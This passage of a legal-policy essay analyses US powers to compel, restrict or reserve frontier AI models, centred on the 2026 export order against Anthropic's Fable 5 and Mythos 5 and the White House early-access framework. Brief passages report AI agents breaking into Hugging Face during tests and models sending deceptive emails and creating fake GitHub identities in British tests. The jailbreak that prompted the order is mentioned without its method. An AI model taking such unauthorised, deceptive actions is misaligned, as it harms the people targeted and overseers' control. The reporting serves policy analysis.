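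The Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger legal basis because Congress granted a power to compel. The judge's objection would therefore fail against an ordinary rated order. It would still carry some weight against an order to retrain a model, because the extent of that power is in question. Rozenshtein thinks courts may be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product, even if a proper statute authorized the order.

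No appeals court ruled in the Apple dispute on whether the government can compel a company to write new software. In the best-known case, the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its demand.

### Orders that fall in between

Many orders would be harder to classify than either of the Pentagon's possible demands. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send in a given time, is one of the easier cases. An agency that wants a higher cap is asking for more of the same service, and the ordinary priority rules apply when capacity runs short.

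A filter that runs outside the model is a less clear-cut case. It blocks certain requests or answers, and the developer can switch it off without touching the weights. The government would say that this leaves the model unchanged, while a developer could say that the filter is an essential part of the service it sells. OpenAI could make this argument fairly well, because its Pentagon agreement relies on classifiers that it runs itself. Anthropic could not, because it was already supplying the government with a model that had no such filter. Judge Lin found that the monitoring program on Claude Gov only records risk scores and can't block anything.

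A developer could refuse an order for an unreleased model by arguing that it had never supplied the model to anyone, and might add that it had not finished testing it. It can quickly lose the first argument by granting even limited access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced limited access to its Mythos model for defensive security work and later extended access to government partners. After that, it could hardly claim that it did not supply Mythos. Hegseth's January memorandum does not cover unreleased models, since its 30-day target runs from public release.

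Fine-tuning on classified data changes the model's weights, but the purpose may be harmless, such as teaching the model military terminology. If the developer already sells fine-tuning, the agency is probably ordering an existing service. But the agency chooses the training examples, and if it includes thousands in which the model carries out requests it would normally refuse, the order amounts to forced retraining. The developer might have trouble proving this if its staff were not cleared to read the data.

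The wording of section 700.13(c) suggests that the test is what the developer has already supplied or done for customers, so whether the weights change is a poor test on its own. Under that test, a company that builds custom models for the military makes it easier for the government to order another. A cautious developer might therefore offer the military only its standard product.

### An essential product from a distrusted company

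Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other labelled Claude essential to national security. Judge Lin agreed in August, treating the threat to use the Act as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

The government could reply that Hegseth presented the two measures as alternatives. A department that depends on a supplier it cannot control can either take control or stop depending on it, and may reasonably threaten both. Dependence can even add to the risk. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over the technology's lawful uses.

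The federal appeals court in Washington has been more receptive to the government. In April, it refused to pause the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic, citing the department's need to secure "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. The judges were writing about AI in general, so the phrase does not show that one company's model can be both essential and a threat. In September, the court upheld the designation with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

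The government's reply works better for the demand to drop the usage policy than for forced retraining. If the military has tested a copy of Claude that Anthropic can no longer reach or alter, it can rely on that copy while distrusting the company. With forced retraining, it would have to trust Anthropic's engineers to make the new model. In the lawsuit, government lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" of delivery. An official who shared that fear would have little reason to order Anthropic to train a new model.

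## Exclusive access: keeping a model from everyone else

Exclusive access would require a developer to turn away all customers except the government, which the Pentagon did not demand of Anthropic in February. No US statute expressly lets officials reserve an AI model for the government, so they would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the candidate laws to answer the related question of whether the executive branch could license frontier models without new legislation. They concluded that it could not, but rated the Defense Production Act and the export regulations among the more promising laws for parts of that task. Two years later, the Commerce Department turned to export law.

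### Allocation under the Defense Production Act

A rated order puts the government ahead of other customers. The allocation clause also lets officials decide how much of something each kind of customer may have.

Commerce's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders, an allotment caps the quantity that may go to a stated use, and a directive requires a company to do something or to stop doing it. If a developer can serve 100 units of demand at once, Commerce might set aside 40 for defence agencies or allot no more than 60 to commercial customers. To make the model exclusive, Commerce would have to set aside all 100 or direct the developer to stop serving the public.

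Under section 4511(b), the president may control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding both that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise disrupt civilian supply enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

Neither finding fits a model well. The weights are not scarce, since another copy costs almost nothing. The computing capacity needed to run them is often scarce, but that would justify taking only the capacity that agencies need, not leaving the rest idle. The second finding, on hardship, assumes that controls will spread a shortage more fairly than the market would. If the government took a model away from every civilian user, the controls would cause most of the hardship.

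Government lawyers might try to avoid the findings by arguing that access to a model is a service. Subsection (b) mentions only a "material", whereas the allocation clause also covers services and facilities, and access to a model on a developer's servers looks more like a service. A court might accept this reading of the text, though it would mean that Congress protected civilian buyers of materials such as copper but not buyers of services. The developer would then want its model to count as a material, though it would argue the opposite against an order for a copy of the weights.

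Commerce's own rules are a further obstacle. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.31, the department may allocate only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy. It may not ration at the retail level or make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that made one developer give up its whole market would break that last rule, so Commerce would have to amend the regulation first.

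The main modern exception to the long disuse of allocation dates from April 2020, when FEMA relied on it to stop companies exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval, under a rule that it extended into 2021. FEMA was keeping those goods for Americans in general rather than for the government, and it was responding to a real shortage. The main weakness of allocation as a route to exclusive access is that a government that wants to withhold a model because it is dangerous faces no shortage. An allocation order lasts for as long as Commerce specifies, but the power to issue one ends if Congress lets the Act lapse.

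### Secrecy orders and "born secret" information

The government can also keep a technology from others by making it secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it do this even to an invention it neither funded nor owns.

When someone files a sensitive patent application, the patent office shows it to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention risks two years in prison. The government may use the invention while the order is in force, so it can have close to exclusive access.

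A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Laboratories protect their weights as trade secrets, and a file of learned numbers is unlikely to be patentable anyway. If a laboratory applied for a patent on a new training method, a secrecy order would stop it from publishing the method. It is much less clear that the order would stop the laboratory from selling answers from a model trained that way, since the answers don't reveal the method.

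Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons, or on the production of the material for them, are "Restricted Data" from the moment they exist, even if a private person worked them out alone. This requires no application or order. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays secret until the government declassifies it, but people with the right clearance can use it.

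If a model could give its users a workable nuclear bomb design, officials might argue that its weights contain Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and that offering it to the public is illegal. Bullock and colleagues thought it "somewhat unlikely" that the government would use the Act to license models without new legislation. A developer could respond by removing the nuclear knowledge or reliably blocking it, and the Act would then not apply to the rest of the model. The Act also does not cover hacking, the capability that worried officials in 2026.

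The government had trouble enforcing the rule even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 it won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A secrecy claim over one company's model would face the same problem once a rival released an equally capable model.

### Seizing the plant

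Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities for defence, but it lapsed in 1953. Bullock and colleagues note that four of the act's original seven titles, including Title II, have lapsed.

The Selective Service Act still gives the president a narrower power, at 50 U.S.C. 3816. If a company refuses an order under the Act, fills it late or delivers the wrong thing, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and have a government agency run it. The section sets no time limit on possession, but the government owes the company compensation.

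The section could in principle make the state the only user of a data centre, because the government would run the plant to produce what it needs. But it has large gaps when applied to a model. Since the Act does not cover services, the president would have to order a copy of the weights and argue that the file is an "article". The plant must also belong to the company that refused the order. AI laboratories rent much of their computing capacity from cloud providers, so the plant that officials could seize might be mostly offices. Copies of the model in other companies' data centres would keep running.

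Bullock and colleagues also considered section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over certain "devices" in a war or national emergency. They thought the term might include computers and servers, but that the government was unlikely to use the section. Very few servers would qualify, because the section concerns devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles.

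### The export order of 12 June

The government can use export controls without a shortage, a patent or a refused order, because the Commerce Department can refuse a licence. According to Just Security, the department's "is-informed" letters had usually concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. In June 2026, it issued one covering two AI models and all foreigners worldwide.

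Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in software before attackers do.

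Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

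Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model to any destination or release it to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

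Lutnick cited two legal bases. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

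Lutnick's order left Americans legally free to use the models, along with lawful permanent residents, whom the rules count as domestic users. A French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, however, could not use them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A business customer's address doesn't show who is using the model, and many people reach it through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the controls could cover even foreign employees who used a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. Its older models stayed available.

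### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Such a group could use the model to hack, or copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Nobody has publicly identified the group or explained how it gained access, so this reason for the export limits is hard to assess.

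David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

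An unnamed official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the agency had been using the model in an authorised test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Even on the milder account, Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive systems, and it makes sense to fix those before a foreign intelligence service gets the same tool.

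The speed of the order can also be defended. Once a foreign service has used a model to find a flaw, the government cannot undo that by winning an argument about safeguards a month later. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) described the conservative course as stopping exports first and settling the technical merits afterwards.

### The objections

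Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, a Chinese company already had a model that could do everything described in the report that prompted the order.

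Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed it by 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories two days later. They warned that the order could weaken American cyber defences. Stamos thought American developers would conclude from the order that their models can't do defensive security research.

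These objections are stronger against the Amazon report than against the wider worry about the model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Officials who learn of one gap in such a model's safeguards can reasonably worry about the next one. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product in press releases as a munition.

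But officials had known about those capabilities for weeks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 for release after helping to test it. Anthropic also warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, hardly any strong model could stay on sale. An official replied that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. That is a reason to worry about Mythos in general, but it doesn't explain why a jailbreak that worked on much weaker models prompted the directive.

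### A model as technology, and its use as an export

The order stretched export law by treating a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had never done this before, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had controlled chips for years, and the Biden administration had briefly brought model weights under control in its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

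In export law, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile part, for example, is technology because someone needs it to make the part. Commerce should therefore be able to identify the controlled items that people need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use, but Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any.

Rozenshtein (2026) still thought the legal framework plausible and considered how far it might extend in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The weights are the easiest part of a model to control, but they never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle the file and almost no ordinary users. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, such as instructions for building attack software that is itself controlled. On that theory, Commerce could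 restrict dangerous answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

The second novelty was to treat remote use of a model as an export. Under the rules, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and reading the answer is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

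The bureau had also taken this view of cloud computing. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June, treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend Commerce's power to remote access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked the power. This is decent but not conclusive evidence, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

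Commerce's best reply would rely on distillation. If foreign laboratories can send a model enough questions to train a copy, access eventually reveals some of the technology. Anthropic has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. The Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. The distillation argument also does not justify a total ban. It would support limits on customers who send millions of suspicious requests, but a person who asks a few questions learns almost nothing about how to build the model.

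One of Lutnick's two legal bases also supports the order better than the other. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons. The interim-control power suits a worldwide order better because it has no such list, but nobody had tested it. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the 2018 Act to require. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

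Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and other laws. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not rule on whether a model is controlled technology or whether using one is an export, and Commerce can make the same claims again.

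### From a ban to a list of approved users

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report summarised in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

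On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. At the same time, the company announced that it would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic made these commitments at the end of a dispute in which Commerce had shut down its best products.

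### Whether the state was the only user

A ban can leave the state as a model's only user, or it can stop the state from using the model too. Commercial customers lose access either way, but only the first kind of ban gives the government an advantage over everyone else.

For its first two weeks, the June order appears to have cut off some government users too. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5, although one said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the agency was using one of those versions, Mythos Preview, by April, despite the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The agency's red teams reportedly lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. The order was supposed to give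 the government time to secure its networks, but it took away one of the best tools for that work.

The one probable exception was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body within Commerce. Its researchers examined Anthropic's new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic built those safeguards after 12 June and reported the tests on 30 June, so the researchers must have had some access to the model while the controls were in force. They were evaluating it, though, not using it for government work. No public evidence shows that any agency kept either model for its own operations before 26 June.

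Lutnick restricted only foreigners, so an agency staffed by citizens could legally have gone on using the models if Anthropic had kept a separate service running for it. If the government already has a copy on its classified networks next time, where almost all users are citizens with security clearances, a similar order might lead the developer to shut down its public service while the government's copy kept running. The state would then have exclusive access without anyone having ordered it, but only until the developer found a way to verify its customers' nationality. Export control gives Commerce no power to stop a company from selling to Americans at home.

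Between 26 and 30 June, Mythos 5 came closer to exclusive access. The public lost no access, since Mythos 5 had never been on general sale. Anthropic had been choosing the users itself, and about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The government then took over this choice. Even when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations the government had approved, and wrote that it was still coordinating with officials about admitting the rest.

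## Early access that is voluntary on paper

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers that officials had approved. The Commerce Department let approved organisations back onto Anthropic's Mythos 5 the same day. Unlike Anthropic, which was obeying an order, OpenAI was responding to a White House request made while officials were still designing a voluntary scheme under section 3 of Executive Order 14409.

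### What section 3 sets up

According to the Federal Register text, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, who share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model counts. It also notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, has the final say over a commercial product.

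The second task was to design the voluntary framework, which lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the trusted partners that get the model next. The order sets no penalty for developers that don't take part.

The order's 30-day window comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as a window before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. Suppose a developer gives officials a finished model on 1 March, releases it to trusted partners on 31 March, and releases it to the public six weeks later, on 12 May. The public gets the model 72 days after officials did, and the order limits only the first 30 of those days.

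The licensing clause is also narrow. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Officials can still use other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers, so the June export order did not breach the text. Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory preclearance without statutory authority, and he cited none. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them under the order and would need a separate agreement to enforce.

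The Commerce Department made its earlier testing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and other leading laboratories joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Under those arrangements, a civilian body evaluates the models. Section 3 adds a secret threshold, a leading role for the NSA, and government influence over who else may use the model before its release.

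### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

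OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It said it was complying because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance and that OpenAI supplied names on which officials gave feedback. If officials could reject a name, they were choosing the customers. Neither account mentions any customer that officials rejected. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new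 AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI did not name the approved customers.

Commerce's testing centre then examined the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

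OpenAI's own account is hard to reconcile with this. In *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, Smillie (2026) reports that the company said it had received approval from government leaders. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, but did not say what they were. He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

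The request also divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, who had publicly defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Who chooses the trusted partners

OpenAI used to choose the members of Daybreak, its counterpart to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By mid-July, both partner lists required government approval, according to Constantin's summary of a CNBC report. Quartz (2026) described a change still under way, in which a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body to decide which partners get new models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

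Either version goes beyond the executive order. Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse, and Trump did order an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order gives the clearinghouse no authority over who may use a model. Section 3 covers trusted partners and says developers "collaborate" with the government to select them. A developer that can only propose names has much less influence than "collaborate" implies.

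By September, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, but the rules were still unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that gets a strong model a month before its competitors can fix its software sooner and perhaps build new products. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the scheme could create a tiered market of this kind.

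### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials finished it, and on 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

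Axios reported in September that officials did not let the companies take the framework home, scan it or photograph it, so the companies were largely working from memory. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. A White House official told Axios only that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Semafor reported that officials still planned a public event to promote the framework.

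Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings, who told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials asked for models close to release rather than early versions, and several offices will share the review. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

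Employees' access would also be limited in that period. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, though the reported wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, early access would disrupt a laboratory's research as well as delay its launch, since its researchers often use unreleased models in their work. The limit could also reduce danger, because a model can do harm while only its developer has it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during internal tests that included an unreleased model.

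The exemption for open models gives developers a reason to publish their weights, even though a published model cannot be recalled. Publishing lets them avoid the review altogether. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry US officials. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those models. Some American developers of open models would rather be included, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

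Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September, Stan reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The White House had not done so by 13 October, when Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

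### Astra and the British testers

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The company had promised in August to work with government agencies on testing it, and the US government was in the small first group with access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nor its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a covered-model designation or a 30-day window. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra went through the new framework or OpenAI made its own arrangements with the agencies.

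Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. On 25 September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributed the story to Politico, which cited a US official and another person familiar with the matter. The White House reportedly wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, so it is unclear whether they agreed.

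The request affects Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The order does not mention foreign governments, and in August it was unclear whether any could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If the companies comply, American officials will have exclusive access to each new model until they finish their review, and even a close ally will have to wait.

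There is a reasonable case for giving American testers access first, because they may discover flaws in American networks that few people should know about until engineers fix them. But the British institute is good at finding problems with the models themselves. In July, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including deceptive emails and fake identities on the coding site GitHub. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. If it gets models later, developers will have less time to act on findings like these before launch.

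### Persuasion and coercion

American courts separate persuasion from coercion mainly in cases about free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done in response. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but the Supreme Court treated its notices as unlawful censorship, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore veiled threats from officials.

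The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association's claim to proceed. They held that officials may criticise and try to persuade, but may not act in a way that people would reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They considered four factors that lower courts had been using and treated none as decisive: the official's choice of words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

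The publicly known wording and tone in OpenAI's case favour the government. OpenAI and the officials both called it a request, and Altman described the talks as collaborative. A lawyer arguing coercion would point to Lutnick's wish to see the model "approved", a word officials don't normally use about a product that needs no approval. Tone helps the government only a little, because the Rhode Island commission was polite too and nobody has published what officials actually told OpenAI.

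The government's case is weakest on regulatory authority. It could say that the two offices behind the request advise the president and do not license anything, and that Trump had disclaimed any licensing power under section 3. But under *Bantam Books*, even officials with no power to punish can coerce. Altman also spoke to Lutnick, whose department had forced Anthropic's two best models offline 12 days earlier. Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model, then issued the order the same day. Courts might eventually have found that order unlawful, but a company about to launch a product cannot wait for them to decide.

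It is harder to judge whether OpenAI perceived a threat. It said it was complying because this was the best path to a broad release, which implies it expected refusal to cause more delay. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. The government would reply that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and had begun working with officials on the launch before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest cyber features at launch, with no reported demand from the government, so caution about a powerful model is a plausible motive. But OpenAI's public statements are weak evidence either way, because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and so has a reason to sound content.

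On adverse consequences, no report describes an official mentioning a penalty, or a favour like the one Vullo allegedly offered. The closest is a source's remark to Axios that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber", which could be a warning or a description of a new policy. A threat can be implied, and both of Anthropic's models were under export controls when the White House made its request to OpenAI. But a court would want some link between the controls and the request, and the timing alone is not a strong one.

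On this evidence, OpenAI could probably make a plausible allegation of coercion, which is all the NRA had to do at the Supreme Court. To prove it at trial, the company would need messages from officials or notes of the calls. It would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech, and whether releasing a model counts as speech is disputed.

OpenAI is unlikely to sue a government it works with so closely, but a customer that lost access to GPT-5.6 might. The NRA sued over pressure that Vullo had put on insurers, and in *Bantam Books*, publishers sued over letters the commission had sent to distributors. The customer would have a harder case than the NRA, which alleged that Vullo wanted to punish it for its advocacy, whereas the request to OpenAI seems to have been about cyber risk. The case would be much stronger if officials had rejected the customer because of its politics.

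### Licensing in all but name

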